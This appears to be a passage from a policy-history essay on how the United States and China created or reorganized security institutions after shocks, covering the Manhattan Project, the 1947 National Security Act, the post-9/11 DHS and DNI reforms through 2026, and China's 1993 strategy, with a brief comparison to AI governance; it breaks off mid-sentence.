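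### The German lead that did not exist

Fear of a German bomb drove the project, though the people who felt it most had almost no evidence for it. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany. Compton assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier.

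That assumption was reasonable until 1942. German scientists had seen the same possibilities, but they judged a bomb too difficult to finish during the war, and their government gave the work a low priority at about the time the Americans moved to production. American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in 1957. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee guessed that Germany might be six months to a year ahead, but it mostly avoided inflating the threat by calling such comparisons "nearly pure speculation". By that standard Compton's warning, which also helped his own program, was inflated.

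British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was making no real progress. Groves would not rely on this, because failing to find a project did not prove that there was none. By June 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson was telling members of Congress about the race in the past tense. In November an American scientific mission following the armies through Europe concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

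The project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, because the original reason for the project had disappeared. By then the plants existed, and the bomb had become a weapon to use against Japan, which the committee had never considered a serious competitor. The fear had been most useful in 1942, when it helped justify the commitment, and two years later the project no longer depended on it.

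### From emergency program to permanent agency

The Manhattan Project was an emergency program, and the Army had no settled authority to run it in peacetime. The Military Policy Committee had recognized in 1942 that a reactor built for electric power would also produce plutonium, so governments would have to control civilian nuclear energy as well as bombs.

Congress took up the control of atomic energy only after the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, made the project public. The War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to help run a new commission. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon offered an alternative that gave civilians more control. President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, gave the government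 ownership of the material that fuels bombs, and left the armed forces a liaison committee. The commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories on January 1, 1947.

A president at war could start a huge program in secret by order, but a permanent reorganization needed a statute, and Congress could not debate one for a weapon that most of its members had never heard of. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission only after the atomic bombings of Japan had made the weapon public. The commission had a growing stockpile to maintain, expensive plants to run and a joint committee of Congress devoted to its affairs. It lasted until the mid-1970s, when Congress divided its work between a research agency and a nuclear regulator.

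### Which features transfer

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI have made the comparison familiar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the history is more useful for describing strategic problems, warning of mistakes and widening the range of options than for providing institutions to copy. The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and we cannot observe what would have happened if Bush had ignored the British report.

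The role of a trusted assessment is probably the part of this case that applies best to AI. Officials can act on a danger the public has not noticed if people they respect explain how it would arise and estimate a date and a price. Such an assessment was unusually easy to make for fission because separate groups could calculate how much uranium a bomb needed and compare their answers. Hatz notes that experts disagree much more about the risks of AI and that its development is hard to predict.

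Secrecy transfers less well to AI. Even in the 1940s, it hid the bomb project better from the American public than from the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy, Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the atomic bomb through British discussions of the MAUD report. Control of materials transfers partly, because a government can track advanced computer chips somewhat as it tracks uranium. But chips are harder to detect, and a finished AI model can be copied.

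The greatest difference is who does the work. In 1941 Bush could reach most of the country's leading physicists through his own office's contracts, and the government soon owned the plants and what they produced. SCSP observes that private companies now hold the most advanced research tools. An official with an equally convincing secret report, possibly written by some of these companies, would first have to bargain with them.

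## Bargaining between rival services: Pearl Harbor and the 1947 Act

Congress settled who would control atomic weapons within a year of Hiroshima, but took longer to settle who would control the armed forces. President Truman signed the National Security Act on July 26, 1947, 2,057 days after Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Japan surrendered 1,365 days after the attack, and an argument between the Army and the Navy took up most of the remaining 692. Histories still usually attribute the law to the attack. History News Network, for example, writes that Truman blamed poor coordination between Army and Navy intelligence for the disaster and resolved to prevent another.

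### What Roosevelt changed by order

In December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress gave President Roosevelt temporary power to rearrange executive agencies. On February 28, 1942, 83 days after the attack, he used it to reorganize the War Department, which ran the Army. His order put most of the Army within the United States under three commands, for ground forces, air forces and supply.

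The heads of the Army, the Navy and the Army's air forces also began to meet as the Joint Chiefs of Staff in early 1942. In *The Department of Defense*, a collection of official documents, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (1978) note that the Joint Chiefs advised the president directly and had no formal charter. In June Roosevelt created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) to gather intelligence and run secret operations abroad.

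None of the wartime arrangements was secure. The president's power to rearrange agencies would lapse after the war, and the Army and Navy departments would then return to their prewar form. Truman abolished the Office of Strategic Services in the autumn of 1945.

### Warnings that nobody shared

The first inquiry into the Pearl Harbor attack, under Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts, reported in January 1942 and blamed the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short. In June 1944 Congress ordered the War and Navy departments to investigate again, according to a War Department report reprinted in *America at war! (1941-1945)*. A joint committee of Congress then held long public hearings and reported in July 1946.

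The committee found that people had failed to pass on what they knew. American codebreakers had read a Japanese request for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, but Washington did not send it to Hawaii. Kimmel assumed that the Army's radar was fully manned, and Short assumed that Navy planes were patrolling far out to sea. On the morning of the attack, a Navy destroyer sank a small submarine near the harbor entrance and an Army radar station detected approaching aircraft, but neither service told the other. The committee recommended a single commander at every outpost and the complete integration of Army and Navy intelligence.

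Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, gave a less comforting explanation for the surprise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. Washington had plenty of signals in 1941, but it also had many reports suggesting that Japan would strike somewhere else. The reports that mattered became obvious only after the attack. If she is right, sharing information solves only part of the problem, because a central office that receives every signal also receives all the noise.

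The Army had proposed merging the services more than two years before the joint committee reported, so the committee's report could not have started that debate.

### Two prepared plans

In April 1944 General Joseph McNarney, the Army's deputy chief of staff, presented a House committee with a plan for a single department of the armed forces. The committee decided that the middle of a war was the wrong time to create one. A panel set up by the Joint Chiefs also favored a single department, with one member dissenting, but the chiefs never took a joint position on the panel's report.

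The Navy had reasons to resist. The Army's air forces wanted to become a separate service and take over most land-based military planes, including those the Navy used to hunt submarines. The Army also wanted to keep the Marine Corps out of sustained land combat.

In May 1945 Senator David Walsh, who chaired the Naval Affairs Committee, suggested that the Navy study an alternative to a single military department. Navy Secretary James Forrestal gave the job to Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had helped run wartime production. His report, finished in 98 days, opposed the single department and argued that the country also needed to coordinate military policy with diplomacy, industry, intelligence and research.

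| | Army plan, October 1945 | Eberstadt report, September 1945 | 1947 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | One | Three, including a new one for air | Three, under a secretary of defense |
| Top military authority | One chief of staff in command | Joint Chiefs as a committee | Joint Chiefs as a committee |
| Link to foreign policy | None specified | National Security Council | National Security Council |
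| Intelligence | An assistant secretary | Central Intelligence Agency | Central Intelligence Agency |

The Army and the Navy each had a prepared plan backed by a cabinet secretary, so the preparation prolonged the argument between them. This is contrary to Kingdon's theory, which predicts that a prepared plan will speed up reform.

### The bargain

Truman, a former Army artillery officer, mostly took the Army's side. On December 19, 1945, he asked Congress for one department with one chief of staff and said that further studies "would serve no useful purpose" (Truman Library, 1945). Time magazine joked that the plan was for everyone but "flew the Army's flag".

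The Navy's allies in Congress opposed the resulting bill. In the spring of 1946, Walsh and Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee and would later delay ARPA, wrote to Forrestal that the bill would create dictatorial controls and allow a president to abolish the Marine Corps. They also predicted that Congress would never accept a single department. Their committees oversaw only the Navy and stood to lose influence in a merger. The letter gave Forrestal good reason to hold out.

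Truman told the two departments to negotiate. On May 31 Forrestal and Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported that they agreed on eight of twelve points and that the Army had given up its demand for a single chief of staff. Truman decided the other four himself. He chose a single department with three equal services and gave the Air Force the Navy's land-based patrol planes, but let the Marines keep the role the Navy wanted for them. The Senate adjourned without acting on the bill.

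The Army and Navy reached a deal on January 16, 1947, when the Army accepted three separate departments and the Navy accepted a secretary above them. By then Congress had merged Walsh and Vinson's naval committees with its military committees. The House still changed the agreed bill in the Navy's favor. It wrote the Marines' role into law and left the Navy in charge of its own patrols and antisubmarine warfare, which reversed Truman's decision of the previous June.

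Truman needed votes in Congress to combine two cabinet departments in peacetime, whereas McElroy later created ARPA by directive. The Navy had enough support in Congress to make Truman bargain.

### What the Act created

In *The National Security Act of 1947* (1947), the U.S. Congress stated that it wanted to coordinate the three services "but not to merge them". Most of the new bodies had wartime counterparts:

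| Wartime body | 1947 counterpart | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee | National Security Council (NSC), with the president presiding | It could only advise |
| OSS | CIA | It had no police powers, and departments kept their own intelligence work |
| Office of War Mobilization | National Security Resources Board | It could only advise |
| Joint Chiefs, without a charter | Joint Chiefs, by statute | They had no chairman and at most 100 staff officers |
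| Army Air Forces | Air Force, with its own department | The Navy and Marines kept their aircraft |

The CIA replaced a small Central Intelligence Group that Truman had set up in January 1946. The 1947 Act required the agency to perform "such other functions and duties" related to intelligence as the NSC might direct. The NSC soon used this authority to order secret political operations abroad, a task the CIA's first director did not want.

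The secretary of defense presided over a "National Military Establishment", which was not a department. His authority over the services was "general", a word the House had added. He could appoint three special assistants but no military staff. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force kept every power that the law did not specifically give to the secretary of defense. Each could appeal to the president or the budget director after informing him, and all three sat with him on the National Security Council.

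Truman chose Forrestal, who had argued for a loose arrangement, as the first secretary of defense. After about fifteen months in office, Forrestal reported that the secretary's authority needed to be "materially strengthened" and asked Congress to delete the word "general" from the law's description of that authority. Eberstadt, then leading a study for a commission on government organization, made the same recommendation in November 1948. Truman told Congress the following March that the law failed to provide "a fully responsible official" whom he and Congress could hold accountable.

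Congress fixed part of this problem on August 10, 1949. *The National Security Act of 1947 as amended by Public Law 216* (1949) created the Department of Defense and reduced the three services to military departments within it. It removed the service secretaries from the NSC and deleted the word "general" from the description of the defense secretary's authority. It also gave the defense secretary a deputy, three assistant secretaries and a comptroller to oversee the budget, and gave the Joint Chiefs a nonvoting chairman.

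Congress also protected the services from the stronger secretary of defense. He could not transfer their combat functions, and he had to report to Congress before making other large transfers. The service secretaries lost their explicit right to appeal to the president, but they and the chiefs could now take recommendations directly to Congress. Eisenhower obtained more authority for the secretary of defense in 1958. Rivalry persisted, and World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 as another attempt to fix conflicts created by the 1947 law.

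### Did self-interest design these agencies?

In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart traces the weaknesses of the NSC, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs mainly to fighting within the executive branch, where departments put their own interests ahead of the country's. Officials in existing departments know more than a president's staff and stay longer, so they have the means and the motive to weaken a new competitor. Legislators have less reason to care, because an effective foreign policy system wins them few votes.

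The 1947 Act supports much of this. Zegart writes that the Navy, War, State and Justice departments protected their own intelligence offices from the CIA, and the Act let those offices continue. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, had to share information only when the CIA's director asked in writing. The Joint Chiefs remained a committee of service heads. Truman had warned that they would find it harder to agree once peacetime budgets shrank.

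Her account of the NSC as an accidental byproduct of the compromise over the services is less convincing, because Eberstadt had proposed it deliberately and both departments had accepted a council of this kind by May 1946. According to The American Interest's *Don't Retire the National Security Act* (2017), Forrestal hoped the council would discipline presidents, because he had disliked Roosevelt's freewheeling decisions. Nobody seems to have planned for presidents to turn the council's staff into their own foreign policy office, as they later did. The House's changes to the secretary's powers also suggest that legislators cared more about design than the theory expects, at least when the Navy and Marines were at stake.

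Mabee (2010), in *Historical Institutionalism and Foreign Policy Analysis*, points out that Zegart explains the form of the new agencies but not why Congress created them in 1947, after earlier attempts at unification had failed. Departments always have interests to defend, so those interests alone don't explain the timing. Mabee argues that Pearl Harbor and the war, reinforced by a growing Soviet threat, created a "critical juncture", a period in which people could change institutions that normally resist change. His argument adds to Zegart's theory more than it refutes it.

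The American Interest offers a stronger reply, arguing that compromise did not produce a bad design. It describes the result as "coordinating pluralism", in which separate organizations bring competing concerns to the top, where a civilian can choose among them. A design that served one purpose perfectly would probably have served others badly. The article also attributes most later failures to officials' poor judgment. During the Vietnam War, for instance, intelligence estimates were mostly accurate, yet Chester Cooper, an official who had doubts about the war, told the president in meetings that he agreed.

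Some of the Navy's self-interested objections were also sound. Under the Army's plan of October 1945, the civilian secretary could comment on the military chiefs' budget recommendations but could not change them. Walsh and Vinson attacked a similar provision in the 1946 bill as a loss of civilian control, and the 1947 Act gave the secretary power over the budget estimates.

This reply is fairly convincing about the NSC and the decision to keep the services separate, but not about the first version of the secretary's office. Forrestal and Eberstadt had favored looser coordination, yet both wanted a stronger secretary by the end of 1948. Zegart is right that bargaining weakened that office, though Congress repaired some of the damage within two years.

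### Pearl Harbor, the war and the Soviet Union

Truman's 1945 message is good evidence of what he thought the reform was for. He began with the lack of unified direction in 1941, then gave nine reasons for a single department. Only the eighth, a single commander at each distant base, came directly from Pearl Harbor. Most of the others, including duplicated supply systems, separate budgets, incompatible training and the new importance of air power, came from running a world war. The 1947 agencies also had wartime counterparts, which suggests that the reform owed more to running the war than to Pearl Harbor.

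The Cold War probably affected the design least. Both plans existed by the autumn of 1945, and Truman's message that December did not mention the Soviet Union. By 1947 his priorities had changed. Inboden (2022), in *The National Security Act of 1947 at 75 Years*, writes that resisting the Kremlin was among Truman's foremost concerns when he signed the law. This may have helped the bill pass Congress, but the January bargain had already removed the main obstacle. The Soviet threat did more to help the new agencies survive and grow afterwards.

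Pearl Harbor contributed to the reorganization mainly by discrediting the old system. Even the Navy told Truman in 1946 that the services and other agencies needed more integration. But the attack did not clearly show how to achieve it. The Army could cite the attack to argue for a single command, and the Navy could cite the same failures to argue for better coordination between separate departments.

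## Public inquiries and merged agencies: the reforms after 9/11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and, like Pearl Harbor, discredited a system in which agencies had failed to pass on what they knew. President George W. Bush responded first with an executive order, and Congress then passed three founding acts over more than three years. The delays grew with the power of the organizations that stood to lose:

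| New body | Founding act | Days after the attacks | Who lost authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Homeland Security | Executive order, October 8, 2001 | 27 | Nobody |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Statute, November 19, 2001 | 69 | Private screening companies and the aviation regulator |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Statute, November 25, 2002 | 440 | The departments that gave up 22 agencies |
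| Director of National Intelligence | Statute, December 17, 2004 | 1,193 | The head of the CIA and, to a lesser degree, the Pentagon |

### Advice that nobody took

Zegart (2007) spent two years tracing 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that agencies had mostly ignored before the 9/11 attacks. Their sources included the FBI's own strategic plan and a Council on Foreign Relations task force. According to a Wilson Center summary, most of the neglected recommendations concerned sharing information, setting priorities, spying by human agents, and getting the agencies to act as a single organization.

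Zegart links these weaknesses to 23 missed opportunities for the CIA and FBI to disrupt the plot. Her count of proposals gives minor and major ones the same weight, and it cannot prove that carrying them all out would have stopped the attacks. It is still strong evidence that having many proposals does little by itself.

The Hart-Rudman Commission made the proposal closest to what Congress later adopted. Formally the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, it was chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists it among three commissions that examined the terrorist threat before 2001. The commission published two reports on future dangers and strategy, in September 1999 and April 2000, and a third on organization in January 2001. The third warned that a direct attack on American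 soil was "likely over the next quarter century", as Firehouse's *Security Commission Urges National Effort Against Terrorism* (2001) reported that March.

The third report of the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, *Road Map for National Security* (2001), proposed an independent National Homeland Security Agency to plan and coordinate the government's homeland security work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*, the commission wanted to build the agency on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handled disaster relief, and add the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol.

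The commission had well-known members, and Congress received its plan politely, but the plan had no sponsor in the White House. A congressman introduced a bill in March, and Hart and Rudman testified at the U.S. Senate's *Homeland Defense* (2001) hearing on April 3. In May Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a separate study, which had barely begun by September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* lists the commission's work among several early warnings that went unheeded.

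### Airport security in 69 days

Before the attacks, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. The pay was poor, and GAO had reported in 2000 that annual turnover among screeners exceeded 100 percent at most large airports. On October 11, 2001, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make screeners federal employees. House Republicans preferred private screeners under federal supervision, and Congress took about five weeks to settle the disagreement. The resulting law created the TSA inside the Department of Transportation and gave it one year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports.

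The TSA met the deadline, but its main recruiting contract grew from about $100 million to more than $700 million. The law passed quickly because the job was narrow, people were afraid to fly, and the companies that lost business had few defenders. The Federal Aviation Administration gave up its security work to a new agency in the same department, so no cabinet secretary lost any of that work.

### Bush's reversal on a homeland department

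Bush wanted to coordinate the rest of homeland security from the White House. He gave the job to Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, who had a small staff and no control over any agency's budget or personnel. When Ridge proposed merging the border agencies, the departments that ran them objected. The White House also irritated Congress by refusing to let him testify formally, on the grounds that he was a presidential adviser.

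Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, had meanwhile introduced a bill for a full department that drew on the Hart-Rudman plan. His committee approved it in May 2002 over the administration's opposition. In a televised address on June 6, Bush proposed a department larger than Lieberman's. The same day, Coleen Rowley, an FBI lawyer, told senators that headquarters had held back her office's investigation of a suspected terrorist before the attacks.

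Bush's critics thought he was taking over a popular Democratic idea and changing the subject. His aides said Ridge's experience had shown that coordination without authority did not work. Both explanations are plausible, and the aides were right about Ridge's experience whatever Bush's motives were. A handful of aides had drafted the plan in secret, so the cabinet departments learned what they would lose too late to organize against it, but few people who knew the agencies had checked the plan. The plan left out the CIA and the FBI, the two agencies whose mistakes had received the most attention.

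The House passed a bill in July. The Senate fought over employees' rights. Bush wanted the department to have its own rules for hiring, pay and dismissal, and he wanted to keep his power to exclude its workers from union bargaining on national security grounds. Democrats, who held the Senate by one seat, refused. Republicans campaigned on the delay, and in Georgia they used it against Senator Max Cleland, who had lost three limbs in Vietnam. Cleland lost his seat in November and the Democrats lost their majority. Two weeks after the election, the Senate passed the bill 90 to 9, largely on Bush's terms.

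The department gained little from this victory. Federal courts blocked much of its new labor system in 2005 and 2006, and the department gave up the labor rules in 2008. The dispute was still going on in March 2025, when the department announced it was ending collective bargaining for TSA screeners and their union sued.

### The families and the 9/11 Commission

On November 27, 2002, two days after signing the homeland security act, Bush signed a law that set up the independent National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States. He had resisted the idea for months. Relatives of the victims, among them four widows from New Jersey, had lobbied for the commission. They went on to press for, and win, more time for its work and public testimony by Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. The families had no official position and at first no access to the president, so they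 were not sponsors in the ordinary sense. They had influence because politicians found it very hard to refuse them.

The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats. Its chairman was Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor, and his deputy was Lee Hamilton, a Democrat who had served on the Hart-Rudman Commission. The commission issued a unanimous report on July 22, 2004, during a presidential campaign, and it became a bestseller. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed all of its recommendations. Within two weeks Bush accepted the idea of a national intelligence director, but he was slower to agree that the director should control budgets.

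Until then the director of central intelligence had run the CIA and, in theory, led all the other intelligence agencies. The commission wanted to separate the two jobs and give the second to someone with power over budgets. Earlier versions of this idea had failed, according to Congressional Research Service (2004), mainly because the Defense Department and members of the Armed Services committees feared losing control of resources that the military needed.

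By 2004 the intelligence agencies had also been badly wrong about Iraq. The government had justified the 2003 invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes some of the new office's first leaders, who recalled that the two failures together had "a snowball effect on the political momentum". Before September 11 the agencies had missed a plot because they did not combine their clues, whereas in Iraq they had overstated a threat. A director who made agencies share information would help with the first problem but not obviously with the second, so the law also set standards for analysis and provided for an official to hear complaints that politics had distorted it.

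The 1,193 days consist of almost three years in which nobody with enough power was pushing for a director of national intelligence, followed by the 148 days Congress took once the commission had reported.

### What the Pentagon kept

The Defense Department contained the largest intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, and controlled an estimated 85 percent of the intelligence budget. Its officials argued that soldiers in combat depended on these agencies and that a civilian director might put the president's needs first. This argument served the department's interests, but it was also a serious one because American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

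Duncan Hunter, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill in November 2004. He had a letter from General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted the budgets of the Pentagon's agencies to keep passing through the defense secretary. Negotiators ended the deadlock with section 1018, a single sentence requiring the president to issue guidelines so that the director would use the new powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Zegart's theory of agency design predicts concessions of this kind.

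The director did gain some real authority. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*:

| | Director of central intelligence, before 2004 | Director of National Intelligence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the budget | Could "facilitate" a national intelligence budget | Can "develop and determine" it | Only takes part in preparing military intelligence budgets |
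| Releasing money | Controlled spending only at the CIA | Directs the flow of funds to departments and can withhold them | Has to notify Congress if a department's comptroller refuses an instruction |
| Moving money between agencies | Needed the consent of those affected | Has to consult them | Needs the White House budget office's approval |
| Running an agency | Ran the CIA | Does not run the CIA | The CIA has its own head, who reports to the director |

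The last row probably matters most. The new director of national intelligence had some legal authority over sixteen agencies that mostly answered to somebody else, and he no longer ran the CIA as the old director of central intelligence had. Mike McConnell, the second director, complained of this in 2007. His successor, Dennis Blair, fought the CIA over who should choose the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country, lost, and resigned after sixteen months in office. In 2010 James Clapper, the fourth director in a little over five years, proposed separating the national intelligence budget from the Pentagon's, but dropped the plan after members of the House objected.

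By the end of 2011, no president had issued the guidelines required by section 1018. Some observers took this as a sign that directors had never used their powers forcefully enough for the Pentagon to need protection. For fiscal 2024, Congress provided $76.5 billion for the national program and $29.8 billion for military intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*. The director oversees the national program, but agencies inside the Defense Department spend much of its money.

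### Audits, a hurricane and the case for the defense

GAO put the creation of DHS on its list of high-risk government programs in January 2003, before most of the agencies had joined the department, because it thought a failed merger could endanger the country. It narrowed the entry in 2013 and 2023 as the department's management improved. In early 2025, the department's information technology and financial management were still on the list.

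Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, killing more than a thousand people and stranding thousands in New Orleans without enough food or water. FEMA had once reported directly to the president, but by then it was one part of a large department preoccupied with terrorism, and it had lost staff and some of its preparedness work. The merger explains only some of the disaster, because state and city officials also failed badly and a storm of that size would have strained any agency. Congress evidently thought the merger explained a good deal of it, and in 2006 it returned preparedness work to FEMA, let FEMA's head advise the president directly, and forbade the secretary of homeland security to break up the agency.

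Congress had voted to move agencies out of cabinet departments, but it was less willing to reorganize its own committees. The 9/11 Commission found that homeland security officials answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees, and it called for one main committee in each chamber. The House created a permanent Homeland Security Committee in 2005 but let older committees keep much of their jurisdiction over matters such as immigration and the Coast Guard. The commission also proposed strengthening intelligence oversight through either a joint committee or committees that controlled both funding and policy, but Congress adopted neither.

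Defenders of the reforms point above all to information sharing. The new National Counterterrorism Center brought together terrorism reports from across the government. States and cities opened "fusion centers", offices where local police and federal officials exchange reports, and Zegart counted more than seventy. GAO listed terrorism information sharing as a separate high-risk problem in 2005 and removed the entry in 2017 after agencies met its criteria. The removal is good evidence for the defenders' view because GAO had no reason to favor the agencies.

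Other evidence counts against the reforms' defenders. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned American diplomats about his son's extremism. The government did not put the son on the no-fly list, and on Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. This closely resembled the failure to put Khalid al-Mihdhar on a watch list before September 11, but by 2009 the government had a center meant to prevent such failures. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed thirteen months of reports from fusion centers and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. In 2015 undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

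Information sharing probably improved, but it is hard to say how much the two large reorganizations contributed. Bush created the counterterrorism center by executive order in August 2004, months before the statute, so this improvement did not depend on a new director. Curlee and Feinberg judge that the director had a modest effect on analysis. The director's common standards included a shared vocabulary for probabilities, which made it easier to compare reports from different agencies. The absence of another attack on the scale of 2001 also reflects two wars, hardened cockpit doors and more money for counterterrorism.

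### Both bodies in 2026

DHS has grown far beyond its original purpose. It has more than 250,000 employees, and in July 2025 Congress gave it well over $100 billion extra, mainly for immigration enforcement and the border. President Trump has talked of weaning the states off FEMA, the agency Hart and Rudman wanted to build on. The department has been protected less by its management record than by the work of its immigration officers, border agents and airport screeners, which presidents want and the public notices.

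The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has no comparable workforce, and critics in both parties have wanted it smaller. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it "something of a failed experiment" in *Floor Speech on ODNI Reform* (Cotton, 2026). He recalled a colleague's complaint that the office would soon need "a fusion cell for their fusion cells", and suggested that half or even three-quarters of its personnel should return to their home agencies. Many of its staff are officers on loan, so a director can shrink the office quickly without a new law.

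The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had between 1,850 and 2,000 employees when Tulsi Gabbard became director in February 2025, and by that August it had lost more than 500, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reported that she also closed three of the office's five national centers, including those for cyber threats and foreign influence. When she left in June 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director. Advisers told the Washington Examiner that Trump wanted to all but eliminate the office (*Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI*, 2026).

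Pulte began by firing 6 people and sending 45 back to their agencies, and he dismissed at least 21 career staff from the council that writes the government's most authoritative estimates. On July 28 he announced a fifth and "near final" round and put the reduction at 30 percent (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). If he was counting from the roughly 1,300 people who worked at ODNI early that summer, about 900 remained, half the number Gabbard had inherited.

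Curlee and Feinberg are more concerned about the independence of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence than its size. In May 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council after he refused to rethink a finding that undercut the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Congress had created the office partly to protect analysts from political pressure, but its director was now well placed to put that pressure on them.

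The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as director by 51 to 47 on the day of Pulte's last round of staff cuts. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Clayton has since halted several of his predecessors' projects and wants to return to the office's traditional work of coordinating the agencies. By November he was asking some of the officers Pulte had sent away to come back, according to NBC News, cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

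The post of director of national intelligence exists by statute, so a president can empty the office but needs Congress to abolish it. Legislators have so far preferred to trim the office. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would eliminate several of the office's units and move its university to the Defense Department. The committee approved the bill by 14 to 3. A House bill would give the office a chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

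The Senate bill would also confine the counterterrorism center to international terrorism and the DHS intelligence office to foreign threats. Cotton and four Republican colleagues complained that both had drifted into domestic matters under President Biden. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who voted against the bill, complained that the center was expanding into domestic law enforcement under Trump.

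## Learning from a rival's weapons: China after 1991 and 1999

China rewrote its military strategy in 1993 after a war it had not fought in, whereas the United States reorganized after Pearl Harbor and September 11 because it had been attacked. In January and February 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, with only about 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq's army was large and experienced, and much of its equipment was of Soviet or Chinese design, so officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could easily imagine themselves in its place.

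Taylor Fravel argues in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (2018) that other countries' wars matter most to states that are modernizing late, because they have little money for defense and can't afford to prepare for the wrong kind of war. These states may copy the winner, but may also look for ways to resist it. Fravel's example is NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, in which stealth aircraft and precision weapons were impressive, but simple measures such as camouflaging tanks could blunt them. A country that expected to be bombed might have learned more from those measures than from NATO's weapons.

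### What Chinese officers saw in Iraq

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, ordered an army-wide study of the Gulf War within days of its end. Its members concluded that advanced technology was becoming decisive in battle, that China's next war would probably be of the same kind, and that the PLA was badly unprepared for it. In June 1991 Jiang Zemin, the party leader and the commission's chairman, said of Chinese weapons, "We really do lag far behind." Zhang Zhen, the general who ran the National Defense University, held seminars on the war. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) quotes him as calling the coalition's victory "a great revolution in the history of military thought."

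These lessons could fill gaps in a strategy the PLA already had. Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader, had concluded by 1985 that total war was no longer likely, and in December 1988 the commission told the PLA to prepare for "local wars", meaning limited conflicts near China's borders. The commission did not explain how the PLA would fight these wars or what forces it would need.

On January 13, 1993, Jiang announced new "strategic guidelines", the PLA's term for its basic military strategy. Guidelines identify the likely opponent, the most important region, the expected kind of war and the general principles for fighting it. The 1993 version told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions". Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of the commission, later described the change, which Fravel quotes at length:

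| | Older strategy | 1993 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | One main enemy invading China | Several possible adversaries |
| Place | The interior | The coast and the borders |
| Length | Long defensive battles | Short, decisive operations |
| Forces | Mainly ground forces | Army, navy and air force together, with more fighting at sea and in the air |

In 1999 the PLA issued rewritten manuals built around joint operations, in which the services fight under a common plan. It cut 700,000 troops in two rounds, in 1997 and 2003, and the ground forces shrank most. China also began importing foreign weapons in earnest, mainly from Russia, Western Europe and Israel, according to Air University's *The Dragon Awakes*.

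### Why the guidelines came in 1993

China has adopted nine sets of guidelines since 1949, and Fravel counts those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes because they required the PLA to fight in a new way. He argues that a major change needs two conditions. The way states fight wars must have shifted significantly, as a recent war involving a great power or its clients has revealed, and the party's leaders must agree on basic policy and on who is in charge. His theory sorts the nine cases like this:

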